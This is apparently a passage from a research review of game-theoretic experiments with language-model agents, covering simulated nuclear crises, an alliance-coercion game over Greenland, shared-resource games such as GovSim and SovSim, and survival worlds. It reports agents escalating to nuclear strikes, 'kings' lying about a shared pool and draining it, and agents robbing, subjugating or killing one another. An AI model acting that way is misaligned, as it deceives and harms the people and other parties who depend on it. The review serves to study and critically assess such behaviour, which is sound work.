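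Models' behaviour can also change within a crisis. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined which targets GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 struck in 90 simulated conflicts. The strikes' average score on a scale of expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The simulated conflict also developed over those turns, so the models may have been reacting to worse circumstances.

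### Coercion among allies

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) examines how the strongest member of an alliance pressures a weaker one, whereas the opponents in both previous games start as rivals. It simulates the American push to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. Six agents play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, they choose from eight actions, such as a bilateral offer, an appeal to an institution, economic pressure, military posturing or a concession. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2, took turns in the roles.

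The weaker allies face a situation like the stag hunt, because resisting the United States benefits them only if enough of them do it. Adl and Williams predicted that either most of the group would resist or most would not, and that a disruptive Russia would make matters worse.

The clearest result is that the prompt's wording affected how often the models escalated. In English, 10.7 per cent of actions were escalatory with the plain scenario, compared with 28.6 per cent when the prompt raised the prospect of American coercion. The share was 10.9 per cent when the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. All eight models escalated more under the coercion wording, Claude Opus 4.7 least and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, most.

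The rate pools all six roles, which limits what it can show about alliances. Military posturing by the United States is coercion, while the same action by Denmark may be resistance, and the pooled rate doesn't distinguish between them. One would need the rates by role and by target to tell whether the weaker members balanced against the strongest.

Contrary to the prediction, escalation was lower with a disruptive Russia (16.1 per cent) than without one (22.2 per cent). Adl and Williams suggest that an obvious spoiler helped the others coordinate on restraint, and maintain that the reversal does not count against their framework. They may be right, but if the framework is compatible with a change in either direction, the observed change does not support it. Their estimates of what each model values also predict little. By their formula, all eight models should cooperate, and Kimi, which escalated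 most, exceeds the threshold for cooperation by the widest margin.

Adl and Williams disclose a more basic problem with the data, which is that their own check classes only 2,185 of the 3,615 game files in their archive as real model calls. Another 1,160 appear to come from a stand-in program, and 270 are uncertain. None of the Danish or Chinese games count as real, so they base their main conclusions on the English ones. But the English sample is not fully filtered either. It contains 77,137 actions, which is what all 2,572 English games would yield after a handful of exclusions, and 387 of those games are not classed as real.

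If the doubtful games are spread evenly across the wordings, they make up about 15 per cent of the games with each wording. They could not produce the 18-point rise on their own, but they could change its size. The program also filled in a bilateral offer whenever a model call failed, which inflates measured cooperation by an unknown amount.

A second headline result, Adl and Williams's report that the United States acquired Greenland without coercion in 58 games, does not hold up. The Danish and Chinese games account for 49 of the 58. Most of the acquisitions came through a five-round routine by DeepSeek that recurs identically in 32 of the games, and this repetition is easier to explain as the output of a script than as a diplomatic strategy.

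### Does a crisis story invite escalation?

Models are trained on a great deal of text about the Cold War, and a prompt that casts them as embattled leaders may lead them to produce the kind of text in which leaders escalate. Payne's scenarios are open to this objection. The first-strike scenario includes the words "Success requires decisive nuclear action", and the regime-survival scenario states that all options must be considered.

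Payne offers three replies. First, some historical grounding is useful because it lets the models draw on their knowledge of strategy. Second, each model played both sides, and its style did not depend on the side. Third, the models behaved very differently when given the same text, whereas Cold War cues should have pushed them all towards careful crisis management.

The differences between models cited in the last reply show that the story does not fully determine their behaviour, but it could still influence it. In the Greenland game the models also differed widely, yet every one of them escalated more when the wording changed. Only a run of the same game with a neutral story could show whether the story affected Payne's results, and his 21 games do not include one.

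Concern about escalation goes back to the first well-known study of this kind, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). It put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in charge of eight nations for 14 simulated days. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without training on human feedback escalated most.

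In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the calmest version of that wargame, which begins with no invasion or cyberattack, with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. The model still escalated, so escalation does not require an opening crisis. However, the prompt was not neutral, because it described a wargame and offered a menu of military actions.

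Elbaum and Panter then added fewer than 50 words to the prompt, asking the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and nuclear actions disappeared. Asking the model to weigh its goals against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28 per cent, while adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent. Making the model's output less random lowered the score by up to 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter see these results as a reason for less alarm. The results also mean that a few words in a long prompt can account for more than half of a model's apparent aggression.

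Newer models answering single questions are harder to prompt into escalating. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 76 crisis scenarios with five options, including not escalating. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in up to 22 per cent. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic strike raised the share of nuclear threats and use by between 4 and 8 percentage points for three models, with no clear change for the other five.

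This is the closest to a controlled test of alarming language, but the comparison version already described a crisis, so it measures the effect of adding more pressure. The country being advised mattered more. Models picked a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Five repeats of the same question, with the options reshuffled, gave the same answer only 43 per cent of the time, so any study that plays each scenario once or twice may give unreliable results.

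GPT-5.2 appears in both this benchmark and Payne's games, and looks far more restrained in the benchmark. Unlike Payne's games, the benchmark uses multiple-choice questions, with no scoreboard, no opponent who exploits caution and no last turn, so the difference doesn't simply mean that the model had become more peaceful.

Changing the language a model reasons in is another way to vary the presentation without changing the incentives. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* uses a scenario in which launching is always the winning move, because the other side has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The payoffs were the same, so the difference came from something other than strategy.

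Chupilkin's prompt is the plainest of all and mentions no nations, history or weapons, yet 65 per cent of its basic games ended in an attack. Models therefore don't need a crisis story to attack. But the prompt does rank a successful surprise attack as the best outcome, and it names the moves "attack" and "do nothing". Those words may make some models more likely to attack and others less likely. Sonnet's lack of attacks could reflect patience or a reluctance to output the word "attack", and renaming the two moves would help distinguish these explanations.

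An informative experiment with Payne's game would vary the story and the scoring separately. One version could keep the rules but describe two firms bidding for a contract. Another could keep the nuclear story but reward both sides for every peaceful turn. If the models made concessions under the new scoring, that would suggest that the lack of concessions in the original games was due more to the scoring than to the models.

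## Experiments where agents share a limited resource

Agents can also ruin one another without attacking, by taking too much of something they all need. In many of the experiments below, the agents would have ended the game with more if they had shown restraint. When the resource collapses anyway, the agents may have been greedy, or they may have miscalculated or failed to coordinate.

### The GovSim fishery

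In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, the simulation that several later studies adapt. Five agents, all running the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the program carries out all the catches at once and makes them public. The agents then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock drops below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

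The five agents can catch 50 tons of fish from a full lake every month, because the remaining 50 tons double back to 100. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, each ends the year with 120 tons. If they try to catch 12 tons each, the 40 tons left after the first month grow back only to 80, and the lake runs out in the third month, after the agents have caught an average of 32 tons each.

If the others hold back, even a selfish agent catches less over the year by emptying the lake early. If four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes the other 60, the fifth ends the year with half the 120 tons it would have caught by taking 10 a month. Emptying the lake increases its total catch only in the last few months, and only if it knows when the game ends. But an agent that expects the others to empty the lake this month gains nothing by holding back, so it should also take as much as it can.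 For most of the year, the fishery therefore resembles the stag hunt more than the prisoner's dilemma.

Piatti and colleagues also wrote versions with the same arithmetic about a pasture and a polluted river, and ran each version five times per model. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53 per cent). With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 30 to 75 per cent. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 runs and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never sustained the resource for the full year, and several emptied it in the first month of every run.

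Piatti and colleagues found that overuse rose by 22 per cent when they removed the discussions between agents for the four best models. In most discussions, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. The measure of overuse is crude, because the published formula counts an action only if one agent takes more than the whole group could sustainably take. Llama-3-8B's groups emptied the resource in the first month every time, yet only 20 per cent of their actions counted as overuse.

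Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They call this universalization, after the moral test that asks what would happen if everybody did the same. It lengthened survival by four months on average and raised each agent's total catch by 29 units. But the program had calculated the amount, so the agents received that number as well as the moral question. Asking the question without the number would separate the two effects.

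Arithmetic was a weakness of the 2024 models. Piatti and colleagues gave each model 150 written problems on each of four skills. One skill was choosing a sustainable catch without help, and no model managed this more than 30 per cent of the time. Scores on this skill explained 92 per cent of the variation in survival time between models. However, stronger models do better at most things, so the correlation does not prove that this skill made the fish stock last longer.

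GPT-4o's restraint was also fragile. In another test, four agents fished together for three months before a fifth arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average catch from 66 units to 35. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch, then cut back after the others talked to it.

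### Newer models in related games

Two studies make GovSim harder. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes communication between agents and the universalization hint, arguing that the hint supplies reasoning the agents should do themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents each need 7 units a round, and the lake shrinks. At a capacity of 100, the lake can supply 50 units a round, well above the 35 they need. At a capacity of 56, it can supply only 28, enough for four agents. Losing the fifth therefore doesn't show that the agents failed to cooperate, unless they could have lived on savings.

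Very simple learners can find the best outcome in the original fishery. *Kant-Q* (2026) uses trial and error to train agents that have no language model, and each agent takes exactly 10 tons a month for all 12 months. The algorithm looks for a Kantian equilibrium, in which no agent would want everyone to change in the same way, so the universalization question is built in.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested newer language models in a similar game called SovSim. Four agents who cannot talk to each other share a pool of $120. After each of 12 rounds, whatever they leave in the pool doubles, up to $120. When all four agents had equal rights, GPT-5 and the reasoning model o3 sustained the pool in all five of their runs, while o4-mini did so in two of five.

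Borah's results are not evidence that newer models manage the original fishery better than GPT-4o did in 2024, although they may well do so. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini also survived every run of SovSim, which is an easier game. No agent can take more than $30 a round, and an agent gains little by taking more. In GovSim, an agent earns only from what it takes, whereas in SovSim it earns $1 for every $3 it takes and 75 cents for every $3 left in the pool, because all four agents share the remainder. Taking another $3 therefore gains an agent only 25 cents.

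The agents also knew how many rounds remained, and some seem to have used this. Llama-3.3-70B's groups earned $920 in every run, the amount they would earn by taking half the pool for eleven rounds and all of it in the twelfth.

### An agent that may take whatever is left

Borah's other versions give one agent more power. Three agents choose first, without seeing one another's choices, and the fourth sees what they took before choosing. The fourth agent is either a "boss", with the same $30 limit as the others, or a "king", which may take everything that remains. In the last version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and may lie about it. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

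| Model | Equal rights | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kings who destroyed the pool also hurt themselves. If the pool is full and the other three take $15 each, $75 is left. A king who then takes $15 earns $20 that round and leaves $60, which grows back to $120. A king who takes all $75 earns $25 but ends the game, so taking everything pays only in the last round. In the runs that GPT-4o and o3 survived, their kings did roughly this, taking little at first and a large share at the end.

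Borah based the game on a 2011 experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker. People played only one round in that experiment, so a human king had good reason to take everything. GPT-4o-mini's kings behaved as if they too had only one round, taking 96 per cent of the remainder and ending the game almost at once.

The models could do the necessary arithmetic. On written questions, each of the six chose a sustainable strategy over taking the maximum immediately at least 92 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini also picked a sustainable amount in all 50 questions. O4-mini detected every false announcement in a written test, but its pools lasted barely more than one round when the king could lie.

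Borah concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the pool, citing a correlation of −0.93 between the share that leaders took and how long the pool lasted. Part of that correlation is built in, because whatever the leader takes comes out of the pool. The leader's share also doesn't explain all the differences between models. o3's kings took more of the remainder on average than GPT-5's (42 per cent against 38), yet their pools lasted seven rounds rather than four.

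### A small shortage of energy

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which agents stop limiting their use of a shared energy reserve in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Four copies of a model each managed an electricity user with its own battery. Each user needed 10 kWh at night and had 7.25 kWh of surplus from the day, so together they needed 11 kWh a night from the reserve. The reserve held 60 kWh and refilled fastest when it was half full. The prompt told each agent to maintain its own service for as long as the run lasted, and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone. The agents could not communicate.

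The main conditions differed only in how fast the reserve refilled. When its maximum refill rate was 11 kWh a day or more, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept it about half full or fuller. When the maximum was 10 or 9.2 kWh a day, all three drew it down. At the lowest rate, the models effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs.

The shortage that led to this was only 1.8 kWh a day at the lowest rate. Ignoring wear on the reserve, the agents could have closed the gap by each cutting their use by less than half a kilowatt-hour, under 5 per cent of their nightly need. Without such a cut, the shortage grows, because the reserve refills more slowly when it is less than half full. With 30 kWh in store it regains 9.2 kWh a day, but with 15 it regains only 6.9. The agents bore almost all the cost themselves in the second half of the 24 rounds, when they had to buy replacement power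 from the grid.

To test whether selfishness alone could explain this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how selfish users would behave if they planned ahead. Such users preserve the reserve if they value each round's service at 95 per cent of the previous round's, which makes service ten rounds ahead worth 60 per cent of today's. At 90 per cent, service ten rounds ahead is worth only 35 per cent of today's, and they drain the reserve almost exactly as far as Grok did. The agents therefore behaved like selfish users who were also impatient.

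The match is in the outcome and doesn't show how the agents reasoned. As Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge, limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve refills and a failure to coordinate could each produce the same result. Their agents also saw only the current state each round, not earlier ones, which made it harder to notice that the reserve was falling. Adding the last few reserve levels to the prompt would be a simple way to test whether this affected the outcome.

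### Learning how much to take

GovSim's agents know how the fish multiply, but in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) withhold the payoff formula, so their agents have to learn from experience. Each round, an agent decides how hard to fish, sees its own results and those of a few peers, and votes on a group norm written in plain language. It can also give up some of its own payoff to punish others. Every agent must eat a fixed amount each round, and the researchers measure survival until the first agent starves or the stock collapses.

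The experiment used two worlds. The lake can yield at most 5 per cent of its capacity each round in the harsh world and 15 per cent in the rich one. If agents in the rich world keep to a catch limit that suits the harsh one, they leave two-thirds of the possible catch untouched and can starve even when the lake is full.

In the harsh world, groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer when they started with altruistic norms, such as preserving the lake for future generations. Smaller models overfished and collapsed early whatever norm they started with. In the rich world, smaller models often lasted longer with selfish starting norms, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little to live on. DeepSeek R1 adjusted its target as it went and often reached the 50-round maximum there, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o kept to cautious limits and lasted about 30 rounds.

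Gupta and colleagues then switched off parts of the system for three models. With neither peer information nor a vote, groups lasted 16 rounds on average. Peer information alone raised this to 18, and the vote alone to 27. Imitating successful peers can backfire, because the most successful fisher in a given week may be overfishing. Groups with selfish starting norms lasted 38 rounds with the vote alone, longer than with the full system. The vote's benefit also varied by model. With the vote alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 17 rounds, while the other two models' groups averaged 32.

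### Paying a fair share whatever the risk

In a collective-risk dilemma, agents choose how much to pay into a shared fund rather than how much to take from one. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and let them pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reached 120 units, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, a disaster destroyed all savings with a known probability.

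If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and is certain to keep the other 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of 36 units when the risk is 10 per cent, but only 4 when it is 90 per cent. For players who care about average payoffs, reaching the target is worthwhile only when the risk is above one half. Human groups in the original experiment followed this pattern to some extent, reaching the target in half of their games at 90 per cent risk and in none at 10 per cent.

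The models mostly ignored the size of the risk.

| Model | Average payment at zero risk | Average payment at 10 and 90 per cent risk | Games reaching the target, all risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 100% |

Gemini paid an equal share at both 90 and 10 per cent risk. The equal split is a Nash equilibrium at 90 per cent, because a player who stopped paying would lose more than it saved, but not at 10 per cent. The high-risk games alone could therefore have made a habit look like a strategic response.

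The prompt partly explains the habit. It called the pool a "climate account", stated that the group must reach the target and gave the players no individual goal. Neutral wording changed little. When Huynh and colleagues told the agents that only their own final cash mattered, Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk but still paid about 20 units at 10 per cent, which strong risk aversion could justify. Under this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid clearly less at low risk than at high risk, with 8 units at 10 per cent and 20 at 90 per cent.

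Qwen's groups failed for a different reason. Each agent typically contributed 2 units per round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which left the pool 12 units short of the target. If the others contribute, a player who gives the last 2 units is sure to keep the remaining 20, while a player who withholds them risks losing 22 in the disaster. Contributing is better on average if the risk of disaster is above about 9 per cent. One player who withholds the last contribution can make the whole group fail. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, only 11 of 30 games reached the target, because five contributions of 20 and one of 18 total 118, which is 2 units short.

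The title *Cooperation Without Adaptation* is slightly too strong. When paired with scripted partners who never contributed, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost entirely stopped contributing once the target was out of reach, while Qwen and Grok each wasted another 11 or 12 units. Four of the models adjusted to their partners far more than to the risk. But in 1,000 games with scripted partners, they played the best response only 186 times, and each time it was the equal split they usually chose.

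### Asking for more than the system can supply

Some resources recover fully each round but fail if too many agents use them at once. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents decided each round, without talking, whether to ask for one unit from a system that could serve one or two. Economists call this the El Farol problem, after a bar that is worth visiting only when it is not crowded. With four agents and two units, agents that decided by coin flip would overload the system in 31 per cent of rounds. Small language models overloaded it in 54 per cent, and large ones in 73 per cent.

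Mori and Johnson's explanation is that the agents reason alike from the same record of recent demand. If demand was low, each agent concludes there will be room, and they all ask at once. If demand was high, they all stay away and the capacity goes to waste. Coin flips avoid this because each agent's flip is independent.

Synchronised reasoning cannot fully explain the overloads. With two units available, an overload takes at least three requests. If average demand had been two units, overloads could have occurred in at most two-thirds of rounds, however closely the agents' choices were correlated. The large models overloaded the system in 73 per cent of rounds, so their average demand must have exceeded two units. In groups of three agents that shared a personality prompt, choices were also nearly uncorrelated from round to round. But the prompts greatly affected how often overloads occurred.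 With one unit available, agents described as optimistic overloaded the system in 89 per cent of rounds and cautious ones in 25 per cent, about the same as a matching random rule.

The scoring also rewards agents for asking too often. An agent gains a point if it asks and there is room, or if it stays away and the system is overloaded. Otherwise it loses a point, even if it stayed away and demand exactly matched capacity. If all four agents ask with the same probability, the Nash equilibrium is to ask about 65 per cent of the time, which overloads the system in 57 per cent of rounds. The small models came close to that figure. Mori and Johnson used coin flips as their safety benchmark, but they had told the agents to maximise their scores.

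Mori and Johnson also describe the agents as forming tribes. These are three groups produced by an algorithm that they told to sort 154 agents into three clusters. The agents could not form coalitions because they could not communicate or identify one another. "Opportunistic" agents asked for the resource in 85 per cent of rounds, "aggressive" ones in 59 per cent and "conservative" ones in 20 per cent. The clusters partly reflect the personality prompts. Nearly three-quarters of the agents with optimistic or trend-following prompts were opportunistic, and 58 per cent of the cautious ones were conservative.

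### From four agents to hundreds

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents by having each model write strategies in advance and turn them into code. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote hundreds of strategies for three games, half from prompts specifying a selfish attitude and half from prompts specifying a collective one.

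In the common-pool game, an agent takes either a modest share of the stock or twice that share. If everyone takes the modest share, the stock recovers fully. The incentive to take more grows with group size, because a larger group spreads the damage over more agents. In a group of four, an agent that always takes double while the others always take the modest share earns about 15 per cent more over 20 rounds than it would by taking the modest share too, and it cuts the others' earnings by about 42 per cent. In a group of 64, it earns nearly twice as much, and the others' earnings barely change.

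Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to switch to the model and attitude of users with higher earnings. With groups of four, the population settled at 91 per cent of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best, and 56 per cent of users kept the collective attitude. With groups of 64, those figures fell to 15 and 19 per cent. The selfishness came from the prompts, so the results are better evidence about which attitudes spread when users copy higher earners than about the models' dispositions.

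Some large groups failed even without selfish members. Groups of 64 Gemini strategies, all written with the collective attitude, reached only about half the possible welfare, while equivalent Claude and GPT groups did well.

Huynh and colleagues ran a similar simulation of imitation but kept every group at six players, and a larger population improved their results at moderate and high risk. When the whole population is one group, the player who contributes least always earns more than its neighbours, so imitation favours Qwen. At 90 per cent risk, groups selected this way reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for models chosen at random. When agents mix across several groups, those in failed groups earn less than players elsewhere, and imitation favours Gemini's equal split. Agents in a large population can therefore cooperate if they interact in small groups.

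### Cooperation that the prompt explains

Yao and colleagues, whose market game appeared earlier, also had two agents bid for shares of network capacity. Each agent values the whole capacity at 2, receives a share in proportion to its bid, and pays what it bid. At the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5, so each gets half the capacity and a net payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half, but the net payoff rises to 0.9.

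The agents moved to the Nash equilibrium when told to maximise profit in a single round. When told to maximise their total profit over many rounds, they changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on their first moves. A third prompt explained that both would gain by lowering their bids together, and it suggested signalling with a low bid, in addition to the advice on matching and punishing mentioned earlier. With this prompt, the agents settled on low bids. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to cooperate when they have several rounds and know that the game is not zero-sum, but the third prompt also gave the agents the cooperative strategy. The result is therefore good evidence that agents can carry out such a plan without talking to each other, but weak evidence that they would think of it themselves.

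From the agents' written reasoning, Yao and colleagues built a model in which each agent maximises

own payoff + θ × (the others' payoffs) − (γ/2) × (the sum of squared gaps between its action and each of the others').

Here θ is how much the agent cares about the others' earnings, and γ is how much it dislikes unequal actions. In the market game, two identical firms each produce 15/(3 + θ), which is the Nash output of 5 when θ = 0 and the cooperative output of 3.75 when θ = 1. As the agents moved from the Nash output to the cooperative one, the first cut its output to 4 while the second still produced 5, which implies θ = 0.4 for the first agent. According to the model, θ falls as the end of the game approaches or when the other agent takes too much, and γ rises after exploitation and drops to zero in the last round.

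The model describes the agents' stated reasons better than it predicts their moves. A single action cannot determine both θ and γ, so Yao and colleagues have to assume a value for one to calculate the other. Their update rule also multiplies θ by the fraction of rounds remaining, so θ should fall from the start, but their estimates show it rising from 0 to 1 over the first five rounds.

A test with more agents supports their emphasis on fairness. When agents could see only the group's total output, they acted erratically, even though they needed only that total to calculate their own payoffs. Without individual figures, they could not tell whether anyone was taking more than a fair share.

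### Greed, arithmetic or coordination

A collapse is evidence of greed only if the agent that took more benefited from it, and evidence of poor arithmetic only if the model also gets the sums wrong outside the game. We apply both tests in the table.

| Failure | Would restraint have paid the agent itself? | Did the model know better when asked? |
|---|---|---|
| GovSim's early collapses | Yes, if the others held back | Rarely |
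| SovSim's kings | Yes, until the last round | Usually |
| Drained energy reserve | Yes, for a patient agent | Not tested |
| Qwen's missing last payments | Yes, if the others paid | Mostly not |
| Common pool with 64 agents | No | Not tested |
| Overloaded system | No, given the scoring | Not tested |

Only the last two rows fit this strict definition of greed, and in those cases the rules contribute to it as much as the models do. A designer could reduce it without retraining the models by splitting agents into smaller groups or changing the scoring.

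Poor arithmetic could explain the results in the 2024 fishery and Qwen's last round, but not SovSim's kings, which came from models that could identify the better plan. Huynh and colleagues similarly found that Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly when asked whether paying or keeping earned more at a given risk, but paid nearly the same amount at every positive risk. Correct answers on a written test therefore don't reliably predict how a model will play.

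Poor coordination is the most likely cause of depletion when every agent would accept the same plan but has no way to agree on it. Agents did better when they could talk in GovSim and when they could vote in Gupta and colleagues' simulated lake, which suggests that coordination was the problem. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also describe their drained reserve as a coordination failure, but they did not test a version in which the agents could talk. If the agents still drained the reserve after agreeing on a limit, impatience would be the better explanation.

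### Whether greater capability helps

Larger models did better in GovSim, but in every run of SovSim's king game, GPT-5 lost the pool and the older GPT-4o kept it. The five runs used settings meant to minimise randomness, so they may be near-repeats. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that better models cooperate more.

Varying one model's reasoning effort is a cleaner test of the effect of reasoning than comparing different models. In the energy study's worst shortage, greater reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level from 46 to 10 per cent. GPT's shortfall rose from 39 to 46 per cent and Grok's stayed at 58 per cent, with no statistically clear change for either.

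Mori and Johnson's finding that larger models cause more overloads is weaker evidence. They warn that the runs with large and small models may also have differed in personality prompts and added randomness. Their figures also contradict each other if they come from the same runs. If at least three of four agents asked in 73 per cent of rounds, the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Yet they place 19 of the 20 agents from the four-player runs with large models in the aggressive cluster, whose 42 members averaged 21 per cent.

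Greater capability seems to help most when the difficulty is working out how much agents can sustainably take, and much less when an agent's role tempts it to take too much or the rules reward overuse. The 2026 evidence comes largely from small, cheap models such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini's Flash-Lite versions. Companies may well deploy such models in large numbers, but their results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would manage a shared resource.

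## Survival worlds with theft, violence and trade

In the commons experiments, agents could hurt one another only by taking too much. In survival worlds, each agent has to gather food or energy to stay in the run, and it can also rob, kill, trade with or give to its neighbours. Many researchers expect scarcity to make such groups more violent. Scarcity could lead hungry agents to attack for resources, or lead agents to strike first at hungry neighbours who might attack them. It could also increase violence through imitation, if agents copy attacks that have succeeded. Few of the experiments vary scarcity alone, and they differ greatly in what an attacker can gain.

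### From robbery to a single ruler

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) built one of the first of these worlds in *Artificial Leviathan*, with nine agents run by GPT-3.5-turbo. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people without a government live in a war of all against all and escape it by submitting to a sovereign. Each agent starts with 2 units of food and 10 of land. Each day it eats 1 unit of food and chooses to farm, rob, trade or donate. The victim of a robbery either resists or concedes. An agent that concedes becomes the robber's subordinate permanently, along with any subordinates of its own.

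All four baseline runs ended with every agent under one ruler. Across 85 runs, most of them with altered settings, robbery fell from 39 per cent of actions before that point to 4 per cent afterwards, while farming rose from 48 to 74 per cent. Trade offers rose from 13 to 23 per cent of actions, but the share accepted fell slightly from about a third, and no agent ever donated anything.

This end state is peace under dominance rather than a balance of power, because the rules prevent anyone from holding the ruler in check. Agents can only rob one at a time, a subordinate may not act against its superior, and submission never lapses. The number of independent agents can therefore fall but never rise, so if free agents sometimes concede, one agent will eventually rule all the others.

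The ruler does not need to be strong. An agent that is stronger by *d* wins a fight with probability 1/(1 + e^−*d*), and the strength scores vary so little that the strongest of nine agents would typically beat the weakest only about 64 per cent of the time. If subordinates could have combined their strengths, two average ones would have been more likely than not to beat almost any ruler. The prompt also instructs the ruler to protect its subordinates and punish anyone who robs them, but the four available actions allow it to do so only by robbing the offender.

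Hunger explains little of the early violence. A day's farming yields the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so 10 units of land produce 5 units of food on average, five times what an agent eats in a day. But the prompt describes the agents as self-centred, free from ethical considerations and placing glory above self-preservation. It also states that robbery can raise an agent's social position and farming cannot, and that an agent with less than 1 unit of food will rob next. When Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its most likely outputs, the agents only robbed and resisted, so robbery seems to have been the obvious response to the prompt.

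According to the prompt, conceding to a robber is the right choice only after many losses to that same agent. Agents normally saw their last 30 events. With one day of memory, they took more than 90 days on average to arrive at a single ruler, and sometimes never did. Dai and colleagues think that longer memories let agents recognise the advantage of submitting. The prompt's advice probably explains the effect more simply, since an agent cannot act on many past defeats if its prompt lists only yesterday's events.

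Numerical personality traits had little influence, which Dai and colleagues take as a sign that language models respond weakly to individual words. The result may instead be due to the values used. The prompt describes covetousness as ranging from 1.1 to 1.6, but the program drew it from a distribution with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 5, so only about 4 per cent of the values would fall within that range.

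Agents robbed again sooner after a victim gave in than after one resisted. This resembles learning, but it also follows the prompt's instruction to rob more if robbery has proved better than farming.

### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami used a much simpler prompt that didn't mention glory or covetousness. Some models still attacked in their world with food. GPT-4o agents often shared energy and occasionally killed, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked, and GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly reproduced and rarely shared. Besides hunger, a possible motive for killing was to make room for births, since agents could reproduce only while the population was below 60.

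A separate test of extreme scarcity put two agents next to each other with nothing to eat. In another test, a single agent was told to fetch treasure and warned that it would have to cross poison and would soon die if it stepped on any. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model did each thing.

| Model | Attacked, no food | Shared, no food | Kept to the task despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|
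| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 83 |

Each figure probably comes from only six trials. If so, a rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 39 per cent, and a drop as large as GPT-4o's, from five attacks to one when the prompt mentioned a game, would happen by chance about one time in twelve.

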